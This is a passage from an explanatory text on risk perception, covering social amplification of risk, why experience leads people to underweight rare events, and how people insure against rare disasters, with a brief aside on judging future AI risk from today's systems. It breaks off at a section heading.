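The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of a pollutant. News of the event then passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call "stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station selects part of the information, interprets it and sends on a new message. Suppose an agency measures how much of a pollutant a factory emits each day. A scientist concludes that this amount threatens health, a campaigner points out that it is above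 the legal limit, and a newspaper runs a story about big business in which few readers may notice the original measurement.

Kasperson and colleagues thought that how strongly people react to information about a danger depends on how much of it there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. They expected heavy coverage to increase concern even when it was balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Disputes between experts could also increase concern by leading people to think that nobody understands the danger.

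People may respond by protesting, demanding regulation or refusing to buy a product. Their responses have secondary effects, such as new laws, higher insurance costs, falling house prices and stigma, a lasting bad reputation attached to a place or technology. These effects can spread well beyond the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, regardless of maker, fell by more than 25%.

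### Three Mile Island

The group's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They wrote that the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had been so costly to society.

During the accident, a report spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and release radioactive material into the atmosphere. No explosion happened, but the report frightened people near the plant and around the world. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Regulators imposed stricter rules, reactors in other countries ran less, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that people may also have become more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering, but they give no figures.

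Operators around the world responded by shutting down and restarting their reactors more often for safety checks. This may have added to the danger, because shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

Public alarm did not cause all of these costs. The accident ruined an expensive reactor, which would have hurt its owner whatever the public thought of nuclear power. American utilities had also ordered few new reactors since the mid-1970s, so the industry was already in trouble. Kasperson and colleagues do not separate these losses from those caused by the public's reaction. Their example shows that a death toll can be a poor guide to an accident's consequences, but it is weaker evidence that people overreacted.

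### What an accident reveals

Slovic thought that people react partly to an accident's "signal value", meaning what they infer from it about future accidents. A train crash can kill many people without causing much concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already know how trains crash. A small accident at a reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause far more concern if people take it as a sign that the operators don't understand or control the technology.

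This reaction could be reasonable. Suppose engineers estimate that a new kind of plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. An observer thinks they are probably right, but sees a 10% chance that they have missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. For this observer, the overall chance is about 1 in 900 a year.

If an accident then happens in the first year, the observer should become much less confident in the engineers, because an accident was a hundred times as likely if they had missed something. The probability that they missed something rises from 10% to about 92%. Even if nobody died, the estimated chance of another accident next year rises about eightfold, to about 1 in 110. By contrast, one more train crash would hardly change an estimate already based on thousands of crashes.

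The same reasoning helps explain why Three Mile Island did not settle the argument about nuclear power. An observer who began almost certain that the engineers were right would change their mind much less. And if the operators found and fixed the fault, the danger could fall again.

Signals can also mislead. Kasperson and colleagues list events that might worry people and what people might conclude from them. For example, if regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding the risks. If a regulator says that a contaminant in drinking water is much less dangerous than other risks, people may conclude that officials don't care about those it will harm. That conclusion could be wrong even if the regulator's comparison is right. Signal value can therefore justify a larger reaction than the death toll would suggest, but only to the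 extent that the event is evidence about the hazard or the people in charge of it.

### Repeating what others believe

Concern can also grow without new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a self-reinforcing process called an availability cascade. As more people express a belief, others hear it more often, so it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible to them. Some of them then repeat it too.

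People join a cascade for two main reasons. The first is that they have little information of their own and treat other people's beliefs as evidence. In one of the article's examples, Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous, and Barr believes it because Ames does. Cotton takes the claim seriously because both of them believe it. Douglas follows, and then Entin, who assumes that so many friends cannot be wrong. None of them is being irrational, but their agreement is no better evidence than Ames's opinion alone. Such a consensus can change quickly because it rests on so little information.

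The second reason is reputation, since people may keep their doubts to themselves, or claim to share a concern, to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades to advance their own aims "availability entrepreneurs". They can be activists, officials or companies. For example, businesses that want to limit lawsuits draw attention to unusually large damages awards.

Their main case is Love Canal, the neighbourhood beside buried chemical waste that Sunstein later used to illustrate probability neglect. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming stories in the local newspaper and began to organise her neighbours. They once took two coffins, one for a child and one for an adult, to the state capitol, which Gibbs later described as a way to stay in the news. People who questioned the evidence of harm risked fierce criticism. New York State agreed to move 239 families,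 and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more. That year Congress also passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

Kuran and Sunstein report that nobody has proved that the site posed a significant risk to anyone. But health studies of such a small community could miss a moderate effect, and early tests had found low levels of carcinogens in some basements. The case is better evidence that the government acted before it had reliable findings than that the site was safe. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to long-neglected problems.

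### Passing a message down a chain

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment that resembled the children's game of telephone. Participants formed 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain read six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

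Most of the information disappeared. In one chain, only three of the 30 pieces of information in the first conversation reached the end, all distorted. Alarming statements survived better than reassuring ones. Based on the researchers' fitted curves, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth position, and the number of positive statements to about 11%.

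The messages also seemed to influence the people who heard them. The researchers compared each person's change in perceived risk with the gap between the message and that person's earlier attitude, and found a correlation of 0.55. On average, a gap one point larger went with a change 0.45 points larger. These figures may exaggerate the influence, because both measures subtract the same imprecise starting rating and could correlate somewhat even if the messages had no effect. The starting rating was also indirect, because participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand and the researchers asked them about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead.

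People tended to alter the message to fit their own views. Those who saw more risk in triclosan passed on relatively more of the bad news, though the correlation was only 0.25. In the researchers' computer simulations, a neutral message usually became alarming in a group already worried and reassuring in a group that was not. The participants in the experiment started out fairly worried about chemicals, which may be one reason their messages became more negative.

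Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether people pass on more negative messages when the topic is dreaded. They had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy, the dreaded topic, and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read a balanced set of articles. Across the experiment, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives.

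Jagiello and Hills concluded that messages become negative faster when people dread the topic, but their experiment is better evidence that people pass on bad news than that dread has this effect. The share of negative statements rose clearly along the nuclear chains, while any rise along the chains about food was too small to distinguish from chance. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. Participants' ratings of the danger also rose about equally for both topics, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

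The researchers also tried to correct the drift by splitting each chain into two branches after the fifth person and giving the sixth person in one branch the original articles as well as the latest message. These people distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. Their messages were not significantly less negative, but with seven chains per topic the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. People who said they knew more about the topic changed their opinions less.

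Neither experiment asked participants for the probability of harm, so neither shows that retelling makes people overestimate it.

### Dangers that draw little attention

Kasperson and colleagues give four examples of attenuation: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (highly carcinogenic substances that can occur in peanut butter). Experts in the 1980s considered all four significant and well-documented hazards, but the public showed relatively little interest in them. Sunstein opened his case for following the experts with a survey of public concerns in which radon came last.

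These hazards produce few striking events for the news to report. They mostly kill people one at a time, often years after exposure, and people learn nothing new about the hazard from a single death. Personal experience can also be reassuring. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of driving, where nearly every trip ends safely.

A risk can be attenuated even when people don't underestimate it. Participants in the psychometric studies rated smoking as one of the riskiest items on the list, so they evidently knew that it was dangerous. But the group thought that concern about smoking in the 1980s was out of proportion to the harm, and too low. The group also thought that some attenuation was indispensable, because nobody could cope with worrying about every risk they met in a day. However, attenuation may also lead people to neglect precautions that would save lives.

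In 1996, about 500,000 collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States. Kuran and Sunstein argue that Americans worry much more about industrial waste dumps than about these collisions because the media report on dumps constantly and rarely mention deer. Social pressure can hide a danger as well as exaggerate it. If a prominent columnist dismisses a hazard, people who are privately alarmed may pretend to be calm, and others may take their calm as evidence that the hazard is harmless.

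Institutions can also leave out information before it reaches the media. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from the air.

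When one danger dominates the news, coverage of other dangers may fall. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and identified 14 events that stood out from the usual coverage. During one of them, the COVID-19 pandemic, news about other risks declined. The study measured coverage, not opinion, so it doesn't show whether people also worried less about those risks.

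Experiments with groups suggest that reassurance sometimes spreads faster than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (2020), participants played a game in which a "disaster" might strike and an informant could warn the others. Players could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in the network. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the danger was real.

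A later experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), had groups play several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false signals of safety spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Participants in the message chains retold articles about a product or technology, while those in the networks had to judge whether something was about to happen to them. People may prefer bad news when retelling an article but be slow to warn others when judging whether they are in danger themselves.

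### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a response "amplified" seems to require knowing how large it should have been. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* notes that researchers have questioned from the start what is being amplified in the framework, and asks whether it is the media coverage or the risk itself.

Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts. They see amplification partly as a correction, because technical assessments count deaths and injuries but leave out consequences such as lost trust and damage to a community. Yet they chose their examples by comparing the public's response with expert assessments, and they could not say that people responded too little to radon without a standard of that kind.

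Their reply counts the costs of a public reaction as part of the risk, but this means any panic can be justified by the costs it causes. A cheesemaker deciding how much to spend on hygiene should consider the chance of a boycott. But the fall in sales after the Swiss recall does not show that French cheese was unsafe.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a narrower comparison. In the chain experiments, they compared each message with earlier versions of it, so they did not need to know how dangerous triclosan or nuclear energy really was. For familiar hazards such as radon and deer, they can also compare public attention with estimated deaths. Neither method works well for a disaster that has never happened and whose probability experts dispute, and anyone who calls alarm about such a disaster amplified is assuming an answer to that dispute.

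The evidence that media coverage changes how people see a risk is mixed. Kasperson and colleagues cited a link between newspaper coverage and people's estimates of how common different causes of death are, but Pachur later found little sign of it outside the original data. Bryce and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that media coverage and public concern are not always in proportion to how serious a risk is, and that the link between coverage and concern may not be simple cause and effect.

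Experiments can show that messages directly affect how risky people think something is, at least in the short term. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (2026), nearly 500 people saw messages that emphasised either the risks or the benefits of using generative AI for health consultations. Those who saw the messages about risks rated the technology as riskier. The type of message accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the experiment did not explain, which is a large effect. But because the experiment compared two slanted messages, it does not show how much of the difference came from alarm and how much from reassurance. The ratings also do not show what people will think after months of mixed news and conversations.

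Perlstein (2024), in *Risk Perception and Interpersonal Discussion on Risk*, reviewed research on how people talk to each other about risk. Although researchers have long accepted that social life shapes ideas of risk, Perlstein found that they had not systematically built this into their empirical work.

The framework also explains outcomes more easily than it predicts them. Every station can strengthen or weaken a signal, so the framework is consistent with either an outcry or silence. It offers an explanation for the collapse in cheese sales, but French cheesemakers could not have used it to predict whether the outcome would be good for them. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers still lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred.

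In the original paper, Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left it to "the test of time" whether a theory based on it could predict public reactions to new risks. More than three decades later, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, described it as an umbrella for bringing together psychological, social and cultural theories. That is a reasonable defence of its usefulness, but a framework of this kind is hard to prove wrong.

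Some evidence suggests that amplification follows patterns that could help predict it. *Social amplification of risk*, an early follow-up to the similarly titled original paper, examined 128 hazard events. It concluded that amplification strongly affected the events' social and economic consequences, and that the amount of amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the hazard and the event. These events had already happened, so researchers would still need to show that the same characteristics can predict the response to a new one.

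## Why does experience lead people to underweight rare events?

Most of the evidence that people overweight rare events comes from experiments in which participants are told the odds, but few everyday decisions come with stated odds. Someone who crosses a busy street or puts off backing up a computer usually relies on what happened the previous times. Psychologists call choices based on stated odds "decisions from description" and choices based on outcomes the person has seen "decisions from experience." Rare events tend to have less influence on decisions from experience, and researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

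Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, illustrate this effect with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents can read that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after the vaccine. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has probably also given the vaccine many times without seeing a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen one. The parents and the doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though both have the facts right.

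### Reading the odds or pressing the buttons

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked at no cost before choosing the gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people.

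| Gamble | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | winning 3 for certain | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | winning 3 for certain | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |
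| 10% chance of losing 32 | losing 3 for certain | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | losing 3 for certain | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, though the difference in the second row could easily be chance. In the fifth row, which is the closest to a disaster, twice as many students accepted a 10% chance of losing 32 points in the sampling group as in the group that read the odds, although the gamble lost slightly more on average than the certain loss.

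### How small samples hide rare events

The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks per pair, or about seven on each button. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. A 10% outcome therefore has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of not appearing in seven draws.

| Probability of the outcome | Never seen after 7 draws | Never seen after 20 draws | Never seen after 100 draws |
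|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 93% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A person needs 69 draws for an even chance of seeing a 1% event, and about 300 for a 95% chance. In the experiment, 18 of the 25 students (72%) who sampled the 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the win. That is more than the 48% expected with seven draws each, perhaps because the group was small and some students drew fewer than seven times.

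People who sample a gamble a small number of times are more likely to see a rare outcome too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. The expected number of sightings is two, and 285 people see exactly that many. Another 323 see the outcome more often, and 392 see it once or never. In the experiment itself, what students had seen affected their choices. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than its probability implied chose the gamble, compared with 50% of the rest.

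Small samples lead most people to underestimate a rare event and a few to overestimate it. A large majority of people who draw 20 times never see a 1% event, but someone who sees it once has seen it 5% of the time, five times its true rate. Averaged over everyone, the observed frequency is correct. These people need not be reasoning badly. Those who have never seen the bad outcome aren't ignoring a known risk, because nothing in their experience suggests that it exists.

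### The weight of recent outcomes

Hertwig and colleagues proposed a second cause, which is that people give more weight to recent outcomes, and these seldom include rare events. For example, a 1% event is missing from the last ten outcomes about 90% of the time, so even people who have seen thousands of outcomes could underweight it. To test this explanation, the researchers split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

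Later research makes this explanation less certain. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found that recent outcomes had extra influence when participants chose when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory should have produced the effect in both cases. Participants who chose when to stop may have done so soon after seeing an outcome that settled their decision, so that the last few draws matched their choice. Wulff and colleagues point out that stopping this way cannot by itself cause underweighting.

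### How large is the gap, and when does it shrink?

Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices that fitted underweighting of the rare event, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that contradicted prospect theory, which assumes overweighting. The gap is well established, though both figures are far below the 36 points in the original experiment.

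The size of the gap depended mostly on what people were choosing between. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing, but only about 7.5 when both were gambles, where it almost vanished on one of the two measures. When both options contain a rare outcome, underweighting one may cancel the effect of underweighting the other. The gap also grew as the rare event became rarer, at least in choices that included a sure thing, and shrank as participants worked through more problems. Bonuses that depended on participants' choices had no detectable effect on the gap.

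Researchers have disagreed about whether unlucky samples explain the whole gap. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) traces the dispute to Fox and Hadar, who suggested in 2006 that people seem to underweight rare events only because they encounter them too seldom. Wulff and colleagues found that unlucky samples were the largest cause, since participants had missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. But the gap still averaged 14.8 points in studies that reduced or removed the sampling error, and it persisted in cases where the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities.

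The remaining gap may arise because people overweight rare outcomes when they read the odds but take what they have seen at face value. When Wulff and colleagues fitted prospect theory to choices between a gamble and a sure thing, they found that people deciding from experience weighted each outcome roughly by its observed frequency. When both options were gambles, people seemed to overweight rare outcomes after sampling, much as they do with stated odds. Earlier analyses of these weights were divided, with 12 finding underweighting and 14 finding overweighting.

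The experimental procedure also affects people's choices. In four experiments with 489 participants, *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions From Experience* found that people made riskier choices on average when they learned the outcomes' values only after sampling. Overall, experience usually leads people to act as if rare events were less likely than they are, mainly because they often don't encounter those events, but this doesn't happen in every kind of choice.

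### Living with terrorist attacks

People in these experiments had either the odds or their own experience, but people who live with a publicised danger have some of both. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, studied the wave of attacks that began in Israel in September 2000 and struck hotels, restaurants and cafés. In October 2000, hotel stays by foreign tourists fell by almost 60% and stays by Israelis by about 10%. Over the following year, stays by foreigners fell by 80% and stays by Israelis rose by 20%, although fatal attacks continued every month.

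Yechiam and colleagues suggest that Israelis gradually became less cautious as they went out and came home unharmed, while foreigners deciding whether to holiday there had only the news to go on. They also asked 152 residents of Haifa to recall how they had responded. About 40% had planned to visit restaurants less, but 42% of those changed their minds, after about a month on average.

Other explanations are possible, and Yechiam and colleagues mention several of them. Foreigners could easily holiday elsewhere, while Israelis would have had to give up cafés or leave the country. Some Israelis went out to show solidarity, and hotels cut their prices. The figures also don't show that Israelis came to underweight the danger. The chance of dying on any one visit to a café was tiny, so they may have overreacted at first and then corrected themselves.

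The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 78 students. The safe option usually cost 2 agorot (less than half a US cent) and the risky option usually cost 1, but the risky option had a 0.5% chance of costing 200. One group read the odds and divided 100 plays between the options in advance, giving 42% of them to the risky one. Another group made the 100 choices one at a time and saw each result, with the full odds on the screen throughout. They chose the risky option 69% of the time, and more often in the second half than in the first. Even the four students who had the large loss mostly chose the risky option afterwards.

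This is evidence that uneventful experience can outweigh a description people can still see. It doesn't show that people chose badly, because the risky option cost slightly less on average (1.995 agorot against 2.03). The groups were also small, and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction.

### Villages with known dangers

Another experiment let people see disasters that happened to others. Ben Newell, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, described it in an article that UNSW (2015) republished. Participants chose where to live in each of 400 rounds. One village was safe but earned them few points, and two earned them more but suffered occasional disasters, at rates the participants knew. Some learned of a disaster only if it hit their own house, others if it hit their village, and others if it hit any village.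 The last group, which had the most information, took the most risks. According to Newell, this was because the information from all the villages mostly showed them that nothing bad was happening.

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments that used the same villages, with 841 participants in total. In half of the rounds, the dangerous villages yielded about 25% fewer points on average than the safe one, so choosing them for the points was a mistake. Participants still chose them 48% of the time, even though the risks were displayed throughout. The stakes were small, with a typical bonus of about $2.50, and some people may have found the safe village dull.

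In one dangerous village, a disaster struck in 1 round in 100 and destroyed 90% of the houses. In the other, a disaster struck in 1 round in 10 and destroyed 9%, so each house faced the same risk in both. People chose the two villages about equally often, although catastrophic potential is strongly associated with dread and might have put them off the first. Their choices differed only after a disaster, when they were more likely to move away from a rare, large one than from a frequent, smaller one. Losing their own house made them much more likely to move, while a near miss had only a small effect.

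### Does a warning still work after safe experience?

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) tested whether the timing of a warning matters. Participants chose 100 times between a certain 10 cents and an option that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read about the possible loss at the start, while others read about it after 50 choices and were told that it had been possible all along.

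In their second experiment, everyone saw the results of both options after each choice. By the halfway point, both groups had therefore read the same warning and seen the same 50 safe outcomes, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have treated the risk the same way in either order. But in the remaining rounds, people who had read the warning first took the risk 53% of the time, and people who had read it late took it 80% of the time. These figures exclude the few participants who saw the loss occur. A third experiment postponed all losses to the end so that everyone could be included, and the figures were 46% and 71%. Part of the effect was habit, since people tended to repeat their earlier choices, but the late warning also seemed to influence people less. As in the Israeli experiment, the risky option was better on average, so the late group wasn't necessarily wrong.

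Barron and colleagues found a similar pattern in the use of cisapride, a stomach drug that received a severe safety warning in 1995. Use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. But existing patients may have had good reason to continue, because they knew whether the drug helped them.

Other experiments have had different results. Harvey and colleagues at University College London expected warnings to work less well after more experience, but the amount of experience made no difference, and the warnings could even increase risk-taking. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Warning* that a useful warning can backfire by drawing attention to something people might not have thought of doing, such as clicking on a risky link. If the harm is rare, people who try it are usually rewarded, so they do it more.

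### A catastrophe nobody has sampled

No one has experienced a catastrophe that has never happened. People know of it only through descriptions, and they have lived their whole lives without it occurring. Research on stated odds suggests that people who respond mainly to the descriptions will give a small probability too much weight, while those who respond mainly to their own experience will probably give it too little. In experiments that combine the two, people often lean towards their uneventful experience, but the results on warnings are too mixed to make this a rule.

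These experiments also differ from the real case in ways that could make underweighting either stronger or weaker. Participants saw true, undisputed odds, whereas experts' estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe may differ by a factor of a thousand, which gives people more reason to disregard the stated odds. On the other hand, participants clicked a button dozens of times and collected a reward each time. Few people repeatedly choose whether to expose themselves to a global disaster, so most may not form the same habit.

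In these experiments, each safe click was a fair draw from the gamble people were judging. Years of harmless use of today's AI systems are a fair sample of the danger from much more capable ones only if the two are dangerous in the same way. If they aren't, judging the later systems by today's is like pressing one button to find out what is behind another. People may be reassured anyway, but we can't tell from these experiments how much, because every outcome people saw came from the options they were choosing between.

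## Do people insure and prepare against rare disasters?

Insurance is a practical test of how people treat rare disasters, because buyers pay now to cover a loss that will probably never happen. Economists usually assume that people dislike risk. If so, people should be most eager to insure against losses too large to bear, such as a flood that destroys their house, and less eager to insure against the theft of a bicycle.

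### Likely small losses and unlikely large ones

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found the opposite in a series of laboratory studies. In the best-known one, participants imagined drawing from six urns of 1,000 balls each and losing points if they drew a blue ball. One urn had a single blue ball with a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 with a loss of 4 points each. The average loss was 1 point for every urn, and full insurance also cost 1 point. Participants bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones.

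The researchers suggested two explanations. One is that each extra point lost hurts a little less than the one before. Losing 1,000 points is then less than 1,000 times as bad as losing 1, so a person who understands the odds perfectly may prefer risking the loss to paying the premium. The other is that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss whose probability they think is below some threshold, which the economist Howard Kunreuther later called p*. They treat a probability no higher than p* as zero, however large the loss would be.

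Ignoring any risk below some threshold of probability is an extreme form of underweighting, since a person may know that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and still act as if it were zero. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, thought this was understandable because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every small threat. They also found that people think of insurance as an investment, so a policy that never pays out seems a waste of money.

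The threshold account conflicts with the usual formulas for decision weights, which greatly magnify very small probabilities. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) show that people who followed these formulas would insure fully against any loss that was unlikely enough, even at a poor price. They argue that real people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones.

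If people use a threshold, describing the same risk over a longer period could change their decision. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years (1 − 0.99^25). The longer period may lift the risk above the threshold, even though insurance is no better value, since the homeowner would also pay 25 premiums. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) applies the same idea to seat belts, which fewer than 20% of American motorists wore at the time. A fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips, but over a lifetime of 40,000 trips the chance of dying was about 1%. People who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip.

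The preference for insuring small losses has not held up well. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure*, gave 118 students in Vienna similar problems, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as losses per thousand. Insurance again cost the same as the average loss.

| Loss | Probability | Students who preferred insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 59.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 59.0% |
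| 10,000 | 1% | 57.3% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 41.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 36.8% |
| 400 | 25% | 28.2% |

These students preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. Theil compared his results with two earlier studies and concluded that the 1977 finding was an artefact of its urns and points. The comparison can't show which of the two mattered, because only the 1977 study used points and only Theil's dropped the urns. But *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses* (Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, 2008) also found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the average loss stayed the same. It concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, something other than the low probability must be the cause.

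### Nothing, or far too much

Some of the disagreement may arise because people react to rare losses in two opposite ways. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. With a $40 loss, bids split in a similar way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

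An average bid can match the expected loss even when some people bid too little and others too much. Suppose ten people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. If six bid nothing and four bid $1, the average is exactly 40 cents, though nobody bid close to that. The average would suggest complacency if two more people bid nothing, or fear if two more bid $1.

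Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same division in an experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities of loss. Many people would pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When participants knew the probability only vaguely, making it 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what they would pay. Their level of worry mattered far more than how likely they thought the loss was.

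In *Black Swan Protection*, Ozdemir and Morone (2012) had 96 German students earn money and then decide how to protect it. Half of them bid for insurance. To protect everything they had earned, they bid an average of 136 units when the chance of losing it was 1% and 131 when it was 0.5%. Students had earned about 400 units on average, so the cover was worth about 4 units in the first case and 2 in the second. The computer set the price at random between zero and a student's total earnings, which may have made high bids seem normal. The other half accepted or refused insurance at a fair price, and probability influenced their decisions more. Most of the students showed no specific threshold.

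The largest direct test of the threshold idea also found that only a minority of people ignored risks below some probability. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners what they would pay to insure against a €60,000 flood loss, at probabilities rising from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. They excluded 59 people who refused insurance at every probability. Of the rest, 80% would pay something even at 1 in 10,000, and another 13% began to pay at 1 in 1,000. People who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, tended to have lower thresholds, but these feelings explained only about 2% of the variation in thresholds.

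The study probably understates how often people neglect rare risks, because it counted any offer above zero as concern. A fair premium for a 1 in 10,000 risk would be €6, so someone who offered €1 would still be uninsured in a real market. Nearly half of the homeowners at least once offered more for cover against a smaller risk than against a larger one, so many were not answering carefully.

### Floods, earthquakes and stolen bicycles

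Kunreuther's interest in thresholds came from real disasters. The US government had begun to subsidise flood insurance heavily, yet few people bought it. To find out why, his team interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of whom had insurance. Kunreuther and Slovic report that many knew nothing about the insurance or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely or how damaging a disaster would be. Even people with firm estimates of the costs and losses often made choices inconsistent with those estimates.

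Most at-risk properties still had no policy from the federal flood programme in 2023, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Flood Insurance in Communities at Risk of Flooding* (2024). Coverage was more common in richer communities, on the coast and in places where most homes were second homes. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that only about 17% of the properties flooded in Louisiana in 2016 had insurance.

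Even these figures overstate how many people choose to insure, because owners with a federally backed mortgage must buy insurance if their property is in one of the programme's official high-risk zones. These are areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. MortgagePoint's *Examining the State of Flood Insurance* notes that most properties that face a flood risk are outside those zones. Owners may assume that a house just outside a zone is safe. That would be underestimating the probability of a flood, whereas someone who accepts the official figure but ignores it is underweighting it.

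People seem much readier to insure against smaller losses than against rare disasters. Browne, Knoller and Richter (2015), in *Behavioral bias and the demand for bicycle and flood insurance*, found that among customers who could add either kind of cover to their home insurance, many more chose to cover bicycle theft than floods. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most home-insurance customers chose low deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays), although this cost them far more than it saved on average. For example, a customer who pays an extra $100 a year to cut the deductible from $1,000 to $500 loses money unless they claim, on average, at least once every five years.

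People who buy flood insurance tend to buy a lot of it. In *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) examined the policies of more than 100,000 households and found that most households chose low deductibles and high coverage limits. Standard economic models predict the reverse, and they fit the data better when the researchers allowed for distorted probabilities. These households seem to overweight the chance of a flood, but the data exclude people who bought no insurance. A researcher who studied only the people who bid above zero in McClelland's experiment would have reached a similar conclusion.

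### Buying after the flood

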